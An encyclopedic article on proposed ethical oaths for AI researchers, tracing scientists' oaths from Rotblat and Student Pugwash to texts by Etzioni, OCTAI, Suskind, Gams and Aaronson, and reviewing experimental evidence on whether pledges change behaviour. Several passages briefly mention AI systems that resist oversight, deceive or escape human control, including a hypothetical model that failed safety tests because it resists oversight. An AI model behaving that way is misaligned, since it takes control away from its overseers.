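# Proposals for a Hippocratic oath or ethical pledge for AI researchers

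## Where the idea of a scientists' oath came from

A Hippocratic oath for AI researchers would be a promise of ethical conduct that people make on entering the field, modeled on the oath many doctors swear at graduation. Since 2018, executives, computer scientists, physicians, lawyers and theologians have written or called for versions of it, aimed at anyone who researches, designs, trains or deploys AI systems. Critics usually object that such a promise would be only symbolic and that nobody could enforce it. Both the idea and these objections are older than the AI industry. Scientists proposed oaths for themselves throughout the second half of the twentieth century, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat made the proposal famous in the 1990s.

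Newspapers tend to call any ethical text for scientists a Hippocratic oath, which obscures real differences between such texts. An oath is a solemn promise about one's own future conduct, spoken or signed before witnesses, usually on entering a profession, as when a graduating medical class recites a text together. A pledge is a promise of this kind made without the ceremony, such as the Student Pugwash text that students signed in the 1990s. A code of ethics is a body's written rules for its members, which apply whether or not a member has sworn to them. British doctors work under one, *Good Medical Practice*. A public statement sets out what its signatories believe or want others to do, without binding them to anything. Hans Bethe, who had directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, issued one in 1995 when he called on all scientists to stop work on nuclear weapons. A licence is legal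 permission to practise, which an authority can refuse or withdraw, as the General Medical Council (GMC) can with a British doctor's.

Even in medicine, the oath is separate from the professional code and the licence to practise. According to *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*, 70% of UK medical schools use the oath, while 85% of the public believe their own doctors have taken it. The General Medical Council (GMC) keeps no record of which doctors have taken the oath and does not require it for a licence.

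The original Hippocratic Oath is a Greek text from between the fifth and third centuries BC. A new physician swears by the healing gods to honour his teacher, pass on the art of medicine, help the sick and keep their secrets. He also promises to keep patients from harm, but the oath does not contain the phrase "first, do no harm". The nearest Hippocratic wording, an instruction to help or at least to do no harm, is in a different work, the *Epidemics*. Most medical graduates who swear an oath today use a modern text. *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?* reports that about a third of US medical schools use the one that the physician Louis Lasagna wrote in 1964, which also omits the phrase. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni later edited Lasagna's version for AI practitioners.

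### Oaths before Rotblat

In Francis Bacon's story *New Atlantis* (1627), researchers swear to keep secret the inventions they judge unfit to publish. English-speaking authors sometimes call such oaths "Baconian" for this reason, according to Lemarchand's *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad* (2010). Practical proposals came with atomic energy. Frederick Soddy, who had worked on radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford, publicly called for an oath, according to Smith's *Hippocratic oath for scientists?* (2007). In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, the anthropologist Gene Weltfish published a text for scientists to pledge their knowledge to "the good of humanity", and Time magazine reprinted it. In 1968 the philosopher Karl Popper suggested an oath for science students that ranked loyalty to humanity above loyalty to teachers and colleagues. In 1970 Charles Schwartz, a physicist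 at Berkeley, required the students in one of his classes to take an oath that science should not harm people, and the chancellor formally reprimanded him, according to UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers*.

A British oath of 1987 had 19 initial signatories, including the Nobel laureates John Kendrew, Abdus Salam and Maurice Wilkins. *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath*, in The Scientist, traces the idea to a suggestion by the engineer Meredith Thring in 1971. Signatories vowed not to let nationality or "material advancement" come between their work and their duty to present and future generations. When Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for a scientists' oath in 2000, Regan (2000), in *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, pointed out that the British oath already existed and that its promoters claimed 18 Nobel laureates as signatories.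 The promoters had also recognized that scientists who kept the oath might lose their jobs over it.

The longest-lived of these texts came from Buenos Aires, where physics students helped organise a symposium on scientists and disarmament in April 1988. The symposium produced an oath in which scientists promise to work only on research that they personally believe, having considered the possible consequences, serves society and peace, and never merely for pay or prestige or on an employer's orders. Science for Peace's *An Oath for Scientists?* prints the full wording. According to Lemarchand, graduates of the university's science faculty were still swearing it more than two decades later. They did so at a ceremony, which makes it an oath in the strict sense.

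### Rotblat's campaign

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and resigned when he learned that the German bomb effort had failed (Milne and Hinde, 2005, *Joseph Rotblat 1908-2005*). He became a leader of the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists together to discuss disarmament since 1957, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. His belief in an oath predated the bomb, and Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, traces it to his teacher Wertenstein, who held that scientists are always responsible for the consequences of their work.

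Rotblat opened the public campaign in Oslo on 10 December 1995, when he read out Bethe's appeal in his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995) and proposed guidelines for scientists, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath". He raised the idea again in December 1997, during questions at a Royal Society meeting in London. Jack Boag of the Institute of Cancer Research told him that Student Pugwash USA was already promoting such an oath, according to Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath*. Rotblat already knew this and had praised the American students in Oslo. In mid-1999 he took the proposal to the World Conference on Science in Hungary, and on 19 November the journal *Science* published his editorial on it. Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999) reported that day that scientists and administrators from around the world had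 been in touch with him, and that he had held informal talks with members of the Royal Society.

The fullest version of his argument is in an essay from the following month, Rotblat's *The social conscience of scientists* (1999). Set out as premises, with the one about foresight made explicit, it runs:

1. Science is not neutral. Decades once separated a discovery from its use, and different people did the two jobs. Now the same people often do both, one soon after the other.
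2. Scientists can foresee some of the uses of their work, because they understand the technical problems better than politicians or other citizens do.
3. People who can foresee a harm and help to bring it about share responsibility for it.
4. A promise at graduation would make new scientists think about that responsibility before they choose their work.

A background paper for the movement's Cambridge conference, Pugwash (2000), claims only that scientists can foresee dangerous consequences "in many cases", which is enough for the argument. For the claim about responsibility, Rotblat borrowed a comparison from the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who had said that people should care what becomes of their discoveries as they care what becomes of their children. He also argued that scientists would do better to restrain themselves before governments cut off research money or regulate research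 clumsily.

The argument that scientists' responsibility calls for an oath rests on an analogy with medicine. Rotblat reasoned that a patient's life is in the doctor's hands, and that scientists now stand in a somewhat similar relation to humanity. The analogy is loose because a doctor owes a duty to a particular patient, who can complain, whereas nobody in particular can complain on behalf of humanity. In 2001, Irving Lerch of the American Physical Society similarly contrasted the professions, whose members declare by oath their commitment to the public welfare, with the sciences, which have not traditionally served the public directly.

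Rotblat made modest claims for the oath. He wrote that it would have "an important symbolic value" and might get young scientists thinking about wider issues, and Times Higher Education reported that he accepted it would hardly be binding. Critics who called the oath symbolic therefore agreed with its chief advocate on that point, but disagreed about whether a symbol could be worth having. He also wanted other measures alongside the oath. He made ethics courses a precondition of any graduation pledge, and he asked national academies to set up committees to review research projects for long-term harm, starting with genetic engineering. In a later lecture, *Science and Human Values*, he raised the idea of a body like the General Medical Council with power to stop scientists from practising, though he meant it for people who persist in publishing false findings, not for those who break an oath.

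### The Student Pugwash pledge

The four-sentence pledge that Rotblat recommended for graduates came from Student Pugwash USA, the movement's American student organisation. Signatories first promise to work for a better world, where people use science and technology "in socially responsible ways". This is an aspiration, and it is hard to think of an act that would plainly break it.

The pledge's only prohibition is that signatories will not use their education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or the environment". Rotblat took this to rule out a career in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The biologist Lewis Wolpert read it more broadly, as barring scientists from the army and the whole defence industry. But a weapons designer who believes in deterrence could sign in good conscience, because she thinks the purpose of a warhead is to prevent war. A researcher who foresees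 harm but doesn't intend it would not break the pledge either, which is odd because Rotblat's case for an oath was largely about harm that scientists can foresee.

Signatories next promise to "consider the ethical implications" of their work before they act, throughout their careers. They can keep this promise by considering the implications and then going ahead anyway. In the last sentence, which adds no further promise, they acknowledge that the demands on them may be great and say they are signing because individual responsibility is "the first step on the path to peace".

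The students' campaign had begun by December 1995, when Rotblat told his Oslo audience that the students had "taken up this idea". Accounts of who wrote the text differ. British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* credits the founders of the student movement, while University of Michigan Student Pugwash's *The Student Pugwash Pledge* describes it as based on ideas that Rotblat had published. Both can be true if the students wrote the text and Rotblat supplied the idea, and his remark in Oslo fits that reading.

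There is no reliable count of signatories. Rotblat spoke of thousands of young scientists in several countries, and Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge* likewise reports that "thousands" of students signed in the 1990s and 2000s. The British group's sign-up page shows 53 signatories.

Student Pugwash USA has since made the pledge more like a short course. Participants study for eight to ten hours, write an essay of 1,000 to 2,000 words or do a comparable project, and submit a pledge text that they may adapt to their own field. Assessors send back work that shows too little commitment. The organisers may write to participants a year later to ask whether the pledge has changed anything they did.

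### Early objections

Wolpert answered Rotblat in an essay that the Nobel Foundation published on its website in 2002. He argued that reliable scientific knowledge is morally neutral and that ethics enters only when somebody applies it to make a product. He also argued that nobody can predict what research will find or how others will use it. His example was cloning. In the 1960s, biologists moved the nuclei of older frog cells into eggs to learn whether genes are lost or permanently switched off as an embryo develops. Some of the eggs grew into frogs that were clones, but producing clones was not the purpose of the experiment.

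Rotblat had answered the neutrality argument in 1999, before Wolpert's essay appeared. He thought it immoral for scientists to say that they need only publish their results and that the rest is the public's business, because they are disowning the likely consequences of their work. The frog experiments show that some uses are unforeseeable, but they do not show this for all research, least of all for research in a weapons laboratory. Wolpert's own position requires some foresight, because he held that scientists have a duty to put their work "and its possible applications" before the public. Unpredictable uses are not a problem for the Student Pugwash pledge either, because its signatories renounce only the harm they intend.

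His point about democracy is harder to answer. He argued that scientists have no special right to take ethical decisions that affect everyone, and that their values may differ from the public's. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western scientists' lofty stance if they had refused to build the atomic bomb and Germany had then built one and won the war. A scientist who declines to work on a weapon is deciding only about her own labour, which is all Bethe had asked for. The objection applies more to Rotblat's committees of eminent scientists, because they would be judging other people's research.

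One fear is that an oath could close off lines of enquiry. Lawrence Mysak, an atmospheric scientist, told the McGill Reporter's *At issue* (2000) that it might severely constrain chance discovery, and noted that fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had helped oceanographers detect deep currents. Lerch recalled the loyalty oaths of the 1950s, which American institutions had used to purge scholars with socialist views. He also doubted that different cultures could agree on what counts as socially constructive work, and worried about handing power over research to an "authoritarian meritocracy".

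Rotblat acknowledged that he wanted some restraint on research. In *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century* (1999), he admitted that a limit on research sounds almost like a contradiction in terms, and said he would much rather see the social sciences advance until war became unthinkable. But since that might take a long time, he argued, preventing grave dangers should come first, "even if it means that, temporarily, science does not have a completely free run". His critics had therefore understood him correctly, but they feared a voluntary promise less than how an institution might use it.

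The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general scientific society, took up the question at about this time. Its survey of existing texts found 15 or 16 oaths proposed or in use for scientists or engineers, most of them dating from after 1970, according to Dyer's *Ethical Challenges of Medicine and Health on the Internet* (2001). At an AAAS meeting on the subject, participants objected that an oath would improve scientists' image without changing their behaviour, that some scientists would refuse on principle to swear anything, and that scientists would never agree on the wording. They broadly favoured tolerance towards people drafting oaths, but thought that an oath carried very serious risks for science.

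The association debated the matter again at its annual meeting in San Francisco in February 2001, where the ethicist Vivian Weil said she had collected 101 existing or proposed codes of ethics from scientists and engineers, a sign of how hard it would be to agree on a common one. Steve Farrar reported in Times Higher Education that the association's committee on scientific freedom and responsibility then concluded that an oath was neither practical nor useful. Its new chairman, Lester Crawford, said the committee would drop the subject because interest among scientists was "tepid". Rotblat admitted that this was a blow, but he took heart from the students and said that human cloning and genetically modified food were making a pledge more important.

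## The oaths written for AI practitioners and what they promise

Oren Etzioni's oath for AI practitioners grew out of a brief suggestion in *The Future Computed* (Smith and Shum, 2018), a book from Microsoft. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI research, wrote the foreword, and their teams wrote the rest. The book suggests only that "it could make sense" to bind coders to a pledge like the one doctors take, according to a Wired article that Currier quotes in *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?* Smith and Shum's blog post announcing the book on 17 January 2018 lists six principles for AI, including fairness and accountability, and does not mention an oath.

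Smith later took a firmer position, saying in Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law* that "we have started to call for" a Hippocratic oath for coders and that students around the world are drafting their own versions.

### Etzioni's oath

Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, published his oath on TechCrunch in March 2018. He argued that the people who build AI software increasingly share the responsibility for life and death that once lay mostly with doctors. VentureBeat (2018) reported that he wanted universities to require students to recite the oath before graduating.

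Etzioni often changed only a few words of Lasagna's medical oath. Weaver (2020), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, prints both texts. Lasagna's doctors promise to avoid "overtreatment and therapeutic nihilism", and Etzioni's practitioners promise to avoid over-optimism and uninformed pessimism. The doctor's promise to remember that she is treating a sick human being and not a fever chart becomes a promise to remember the human beings behind the "zeros and ones". Both promise to respect privacy and not to play God, and the practitioner also promises not to let her technology do so.

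Two of Etzioni's promises have no counterpart in Lasagna's text: to consider whether one's work perpetuates historical bias or creates new inequality, and to have AI collaborate with people instead of replacing them. Lasagna's doctors also promise not to be ashamed to say "I know not", and to call in colleagues when a patient needs them. Etzioni cut this promise and kept only a mention of "the limitations of AI". Developers could use it, because they often release systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

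Changing the subject of a sentence weakens the oath further. Lasagna's doctor promises, "I will prevent disease whenever I can". In Etzioni's version this becomes "My AI will prevent harm whenever it can". People can't promise what their software will do, so the sentence makes sense only as a promise to try to build such software, and it doesn't specify how hard they must try.

All doctors go through medical school and can take an oath at graduation, but Weaver pointed out that nobody has to graduate from any particular school to develop AI. He suggested that employers require an oath from new hires instead.

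### What later texts ask people to promise

Later authors borrowed less from Lasagna and disagreed about what kind of promise an oath should contain. The draft Oxford Oath consists mainly of promises about attitude. It comes from the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), whose largest contingent is Christian theologians. *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (Drake, 2026) reports that people in the industry had approached Oxford's theology faculty for ethical guidance. The group held a drafting workshop on 22 and 23 September 2025 (OCTAI, *Looking Ahead*, 2025).

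In OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, practitioners promise to "bring optimism and caution" to their work, to approach it with humility and to honour the dignity of humanity. Nobody can observe whether a colleague is humble, and someone who ships a product and someone who holds it back could both claim to have shown optimism and caution. The promise to make one's work "governable" is more definite, since it suggests that somebody must be able to inspect and correct the system. Drake wrote at this level because most people in AI run neither companies nor governments, yet still make moral decisions in their daily work.

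In June 2026 nobody could yet formally take the Oxford Oath. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners* invites the public to propose edits, while OCTAI's *Methodology* describes the text as "settling into a durable form". People who take the oath will do so before witnesses, either in the presence of God or in the light of truth and their own conscience. Supporters can already sign a companion open letter. OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* listed 97 confirmed signatories in late May. Drake said on 9 June that the group would reflect for some months before trying to form a fellowship of people who had taken the oath.

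Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, preferred outright prohibitions. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025) named her text the Hinton Oath after Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has warned that AI systems could evolve beyond human control. Engineers would promise not to create tools that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed" or build systems designed to deceive, "including deepfakes and false personas". These bans may reach further than she intended. The ban on irreversible tools would seem to rule out openly releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because the developer can't recall the copies. The ban on false personas might cover a chatbot that plays a fictional character. Suskind offered the text as a starting place for people who understand the field better than she does.

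Sceptics at the AAAS meeting had predicted that scientists would never agree on the wording of an oath, and authors who prohibit weapons work do disagree about how much of it to prohibit. Siafakas (2021), in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, proposed that AI scientists should never use AI to develop "autonomous, nuclear, biological, chemical, or other lethal weapons". Gams (2025), in *The Oath of Researchers and Developers*, accepts military work unless the harm clearly outweighs the benefits. He forbids, for example, fully autonomous weapons for use on humans and systems that give AI a decisive role in using nuclear bombs. An engineer who used AI to design a guided missile would break Siafakas's oath but might well not break Gams's.

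Gams also asks researchers to support only colleagues who follow the oath and to press for the removal of the others "from scientific ranks". His examples of established fact range from the shape of the Earth to disputed questions about sex and gender. A clause like this could turn an oath into the kind of loyalty test Lerch feared.

Other texts put honesty first. *A Hippocratic Oath for Technologists* (Abbas, Senges and Howard, 2018) bases its oath on understanding the ethical implications of a technology for everyone it affects, telling the truth about its capabilities and disadvantages, and acting responsibly in morally challenging situations. The promise of truthfulness restores some of what Etzioni cut, and it is easier to check than a promise of humility because an investigator can compare what a practitioner told customers with what her tests found.

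In August 2019 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out ten promises for people in science and technology generally in *A nerdocratic oath*. They vow never to let anyone make them "a cog", and to "make a stink, resign, leak to the press, sabotage" before they go along quietly with decisions that violate their values. A reader who was his family's only earner objected that losing his job could have left them homeless. Signatories of the Oxford letter make a gentler promise, to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and acknowledge that people differ in their power to speak out.

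Students at an AI academy in Barcelona sign a promise to "disobey unjust requests" (The Sociable, 2019). Siafakas goes furthest, with a promise to prevent misconduct "even if my life is in danger". Some practitioners resist their employers. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts how he fought Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside the company, but Google signed it anyway.

| Author | Year | Who would swear | Strictest clause |
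|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | 2018 | University students, before graduating | Not to play at God, "nor let my technology do so" |
| Abbas and colleagues | 2018 | University students, and employees who wish to | To tell the truth about a technology's capabilities and disadvantages |
| Aaronson | 2019 | People in science and technology | To protest, resign, leak or sabotage before going along quietly |
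| Siafakas | 2021 | Students and scientists in AI and related fields | To prevent misconduct "even if my life is in danger" |
| Suskind | 2025 | AI engineers | Not to create tools that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed" |
| Gams | 2025 | Researchers and developers | To press for the exclusion of people who do not follow the oath |
| OCTAI | 2025–26 (draft) | AI practitioners, religious or secular | To make one's work "governable" |

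### An engineer and a failed safety test

Suppose managers tell an engineer to help release a model that failed the company's own safety tests. The managers admit it failed but say the benefits outweigh the risk.

The draft Oxford Oath requires her to describe her work honestly, so she can't call the model safe. She has also promised to "build with restraint", which counts against the release, and to advance the common good, which her managers say the release will do. If the tests showed that operators could not control the model, her promise to keep her work governable would give her a good reason to refuse. Otherwise the decision is hers. The advice about conscience, which is in the open letter and not the oath, would let her speak up or judge that doing so would be unwise.

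Suskind's text gives a firm answer in some versions of the case. An engineer who helped to build a model that resists oversight has broken her promise even before anyone releases it. But the prohibition covers creating such tools, so a colleague who joined only for the launch could argue that it doesn't apply to him. If the model failed for some other reason, perhaps because it gave users dangerous advice about medicines, no prohibition clearly applies. The engineer must still ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks, but she keeps that promise just by asking, whatever the answer.

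The promise of truthfulness in Abbas and colleagues' text applies whichever test the model failed. The practitioner may not help write a launch announcement that hides the result, but she may help release the model if the company discloses the model's weaknesses. Her duty is less clear if the company discloses nothing and asks her only to write code, because her managers already know the truth and she hasn't lied to anyone. The text also includes a promise to act responsibly in morally challenging situations, but this doesn't settle whether she should inform customers or a regulator.

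Under Aaronson's oath, an engineer can't excuse her work by saying that a supervisor told her to do it. If she thinks releasing a tool is wrong, she may not go along quietly. But she could protest and then do the work, because Aaronson lists protest alongside resignation and sabotage and doesn't say when one of them is enough. She may also come to agree with her managers, since Aaronson lets people judge that the good of a tool outweighs the bad, provided they watch for self-serving bias. Two engineers could therefore both keep the oath while one leaks the test results to a newspaper and the other releases the tool.

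None of the four texts forbids the release in every version of the case. A narrower clause would, such as "I will not help to release a model that has failed its developer's safety tests." She could follow it without a theory of harm, and a colleague could tell whether she had kept it. But the company could get around it by making the tests easier, so she would also need to promise something about the tests.

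### The vagueness objection

Critics object that these oaths are too vague to guide anyone, and the engineer's case partly supports this objection. A promise to benefit humanity doesn't help her against managers who sincerely believe they are doing so.

Medical oaths are worded as broadly as those for AI practitioners, but a particular patient's condition and wishes help a doctor decide what counts as harm. AI may harm millions of strangers, years after the work that contributed to the harm. One team collects the data, another trains the model, somebody else tests it, and a customer decides how to use it, so each of them can point to others who might have prevented the harm. Sharma (2025), who favors licensing AI engineers, nevertheless argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that the problem lies mainly with the engineers rather than the technology.

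One commenter on Aaronson's blog concluded that oaths are useless outside medicine because the greatest harms are unforeseeable side effects of work that seemed good at the time. That may be true of the Industrial Revolution, one of his examples, but an engineer with a failed test result in front of her can foresee the harm.

Another commenter asked what happens when a person's values are awful, and imagined a germ-warfare enthusiast who resigns on discovering that he has been doing cancer research. Aaronson replied that he could not state the right values exactly without "extremely specific ideological commitments" that would be out of place in a general oath. He wanted people with different politics to be able to swear it, so he deliberately left the values vague and prescribed checks on whether people act consistently with their own highest values. He thought these checks would do more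 good than harm to the extent that people share basic moral intuitions, and he took wrongdoers' eagerness to hide what they have done as a sign that people do share them.

A narrower pledge can be more precise. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits signatories not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which it describes as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". A signatory whose employer asks her to write software that picks human targets and fires on them knows that she must refuse. When Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge that July, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it, including Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. The pledge page has since shown 5,218 signatures.

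The signatories presented their promise as a stopgap until governments made laws against such weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still asking states to start negotiating a treaty that November.

This precision makes the pledge narrow. A signatory may still build a weapon that fires only when a human approves each target, or a surveillance system that helps an army find people to kill. The pledge also offers no guidance to the engineer with the failed model.

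Even a narrow definition leaves some cases open to dispute. Elon Musk signed the pledge in 2018, when he sat on the institute's board, according to Fortune (2018). Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported in February 2026 that two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, had entered a contest to produce voice-controlled drone swarms. Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* contrasted this with Musk's signature. According to The Decoder, later phases of the contest include finding and engaging targets. The pledge doesn't cover a swarm whose operator names each target aloud, because a human has selected the targets, but it seems to cover one whose operator tells it to clear an area and lets the software choose what to hit.

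Weaver's own ten-point oath commits developers to understand how their work functions "in all ways" and to be able to explain any particular output. The promise is precise, but nobody who trains large neural networks can keep it today, so a conscientious developer would have to refuse the oath or stop training them.

D'Agostino (2022) interviewed people for and against an AI oath in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. John Nosta, a member of Google's health advisory board, thought an oath was more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution. He compared AI to fire, which societies manage with legislation and insurance. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research and trusted the people whose careers are devoted to keeping AI consistent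 with society's values.

On the other side, Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, an AI researcher at Yale, called an oath "a necessity" and wanted the public to demand ethical standards. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental professor at Boston University and visiting researcher at Google, thought oaths would be hard to implement but would give overarching guidance and formalise what the community expects. She noted that AI practitioners need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most. Nosta and Roy showed that an oath can't replace law or patient research, but none of the supporters had proposed that it should. Neither critic explained why an oath would hinder either.

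Supporters disagreed about how many oaths there should be. Siafakas wanted a single universal oath because he thought it would give AI scientists common values, as the Hippocratic Oath had done for doctors. Spiros Margaris, a venture capitalist, thought it was impossible to define the ultimate oath and wanted to allow as many versions as people could think of. D'Agostino observed that people who work in AI come from fields as different as agriculture, finance and the military. This supports Margaris's view, because an oath that all of them could swear would have to be general. Separate pledges for weapons, medical software or the release of new models could be as specific as the 2018 pledge, but practitioners might then sign only the ones that would not restrict their own work.

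## Whether a voluntary promise changes what people do

According to the symbolic objection, researchers with a conscience would behave well without an oath, and those who lack a conscience will swear it and then do as they please. If every researcher fits one of these descriptions, an oath changes nobody's conduct. Rotblat partly agreed, since he claimed little more than symbolic value for his own oath.

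But the two groups leave out the many researchers who mean well and still give way under pressure from a deadline, a bonus or a manager. The engineer whose managers want to release a model that failed its safety tests could easily be one of them. The objection fails if a promise makes people like her even slightly more likely to resist.

### How a promise might work

Defenders of oaths can point to four ways a promise might change what people do. One is by reminding them. People who cheat a little usually still want to think well of themselves, so they need an excuse, and a recent promise makes the excuse harder to believe. If this is right, a promise should work best when it names the act and comes just before it, and a graduation oath would come years too early.

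A promise may also help form a professional identity. A woman who thinks of herself as a doctor, not only as a hospital's employee, has standards that the hospital didn't give her and can't withdraw. Any such effect would build over a career, so a short experiment would miss it.

Anyone who breaks a public promise also risks criticism, although that risk didn't keep Elon Musk's companies out of the Pentagon's drone contest. The risk also depends on the promise being worded clearly enough for other people to spot a breach.

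Finally, a promise gives an employee a reason to refuse an order. "I have sworn not to do this" is easier to say to a manager than "I would rather not", and it doesn't invite a debate about costs and benefits. In its review of earlier research, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) lists as one benefit of a company code that it gives employees a reason to decline unethical work.

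### Honesty oaths in a tax game

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers paid participants to sort numbers into odd and even, then asked them to report their earnings. Participants paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported, which went to the Red Cross. Anyone who under-reported paid less tax and faced no penalty. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 21 oaths or to no oath, with roughly a thousand in each group.

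People who saw no oath reported 82.3% of their income on average, and people who saw one reported 86.2%. The difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.09), and psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 small. Ten of the 21 oaths reliably increased the share of income people reported compared with no oath, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

| What people promised or affirmed | Share of income reported | People who under-reported | Reliably better than no oath? |
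|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | – |
| To be honest "when reporting my final income" | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| That misreporting is forbidden, and to be honest | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
| To be honest in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| That "I am an honest person", and to be honest | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
| To be honest, swearing "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| To be honest, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

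The most effective wording named the act and nearly halved the lost tax, from 21.9% of what people owed to 11.6%. Appeals to honour, character, trust and compassion had no detectable effect, which is discouraging for AI oaths that rely on such language. The 2018 weapons pledge is closer to the wordings that worked because it names what its signatories will not do. This ranking is tentative, however, because no oath reliably beat the plain promise to be honest in the study once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

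Oaths that take more effort seem to work better in some cases. The best oath raised reported income by 12.6 points among people who had to retype it and by 5.0 points among people who only ticked a box. Timing mattered less. Oaths taken just before the income report did about three points better than oaths taken before the sorting task, but the researchers had set five points as the smallest difference worth caring about.

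A well-known 2012 paper reported that people cheat less when they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. Its authors later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after outside analysts found signs of fabrication in the data from one of its experiments. Published studies probably overstate the effect of honesty pledges in general. Zickfeld and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 124 effects with an average of d = 0.27, which fell to as little as 0.14 after a correction for journals' preference for positive findings.

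Their own experiment doesn't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of being reminded of the rules, because no group read the same sentences without committing to them. A notice that misreporting is forbidden might have worked just as well.

### Programmers and a code of ethics

McNamara and colleagues tested a code of ethics on people closer to the AI industry. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, and saw a short version of that code. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 dilemmas, most of them drawn from real cases.

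The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could put company data on a personal drive to work from home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have done it, and so would six of the 56 who hadn't.

This finding is weaker evidence against oaths than it looks. Participants read the code but did not swear to it, they only said what they would do, and the sample was too small to reveal a modest effect. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so both groups had some reminder of ethics.

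News stories may influence people more than codes of ethics do. Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the story said they would write such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that an ethics course built on real cases might achieve more than an oath taken at the end of the course.

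### From a game to a career

A participant in the tax game earned 49 pence on average, so a complete lie saved about 17 pence. An engineer who refuses to work on a release may lose her salary, her shares and sometimes her right to stay in the country. Participants made their choice within minutes of the oath, but the engineer may face hers ten years later. She can also sincerely come to agree with her managers, whereas a participant who lies in the game knows she is lying. In the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, says it is difficult to generalise the findings even to real tax evasion.

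All this suggests that an oath would influence people less in a career than in the game. But the game was anonymous, so reputation and professional identity could have little effect, and Zickfeld and colleagues suspect that appeals to self-image might work better when other people are watching. Their experiment mainly tests the effect of the reminder. Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, suggests that workplaces could use specific oaths at the time of a decision. At an AI company, engineers might sign a statement about the test results before each release, which would fit the evidence better than a ceremony at graduation.

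Many oaths outside the laboratory don't rely on the promise alone. Zickfeld's examples in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* are the courtroom oath and the Dutch bankers' oath, and a witness who lies in court can go to prison.

### The evidence from medicine

Nearly all American medical schools use an oath. An often-repeated figure puts the share at 48%, but that is the response rate to a survey. Dossabhoy, Feng and Desai (2018) contacted 141 schools for *The Use and Relevance of the Hippocratic Oath in 2015*, and all 67 that replied used an oath. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* puts the share at about 98% of graduates. The fullest count, from 2014 and 2015, covered 150 of the 153 medical schools in the United States and Canada and found only one without an oath.

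British practice is more mixed. Of the 27 medical schools that replied to a 2017 survey, 19 required an oath and three invited students to take one, according to *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools*. Cambridge thought an oath inappropriate and had its graduates affirm the General Medical Council's list of a doctor's duties instead.

Antiel, Curlin and colleagues surveyed 1,032 practising American doctors in 2009 for *The impact of medical school oaths and other professional codes of ethics* (2011). Nearly 80% had taken part in an oath ceremony, but only 26% said the oath had significantly influenced their practice, according to *Medical oaths less of a moral compass for physicians* (2011). Curlin concluded that for most doctors the oath is "just something that happens". More than 90% named their own sense of right and wrong as a guide, while 16% named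 the American Medical Association's code.

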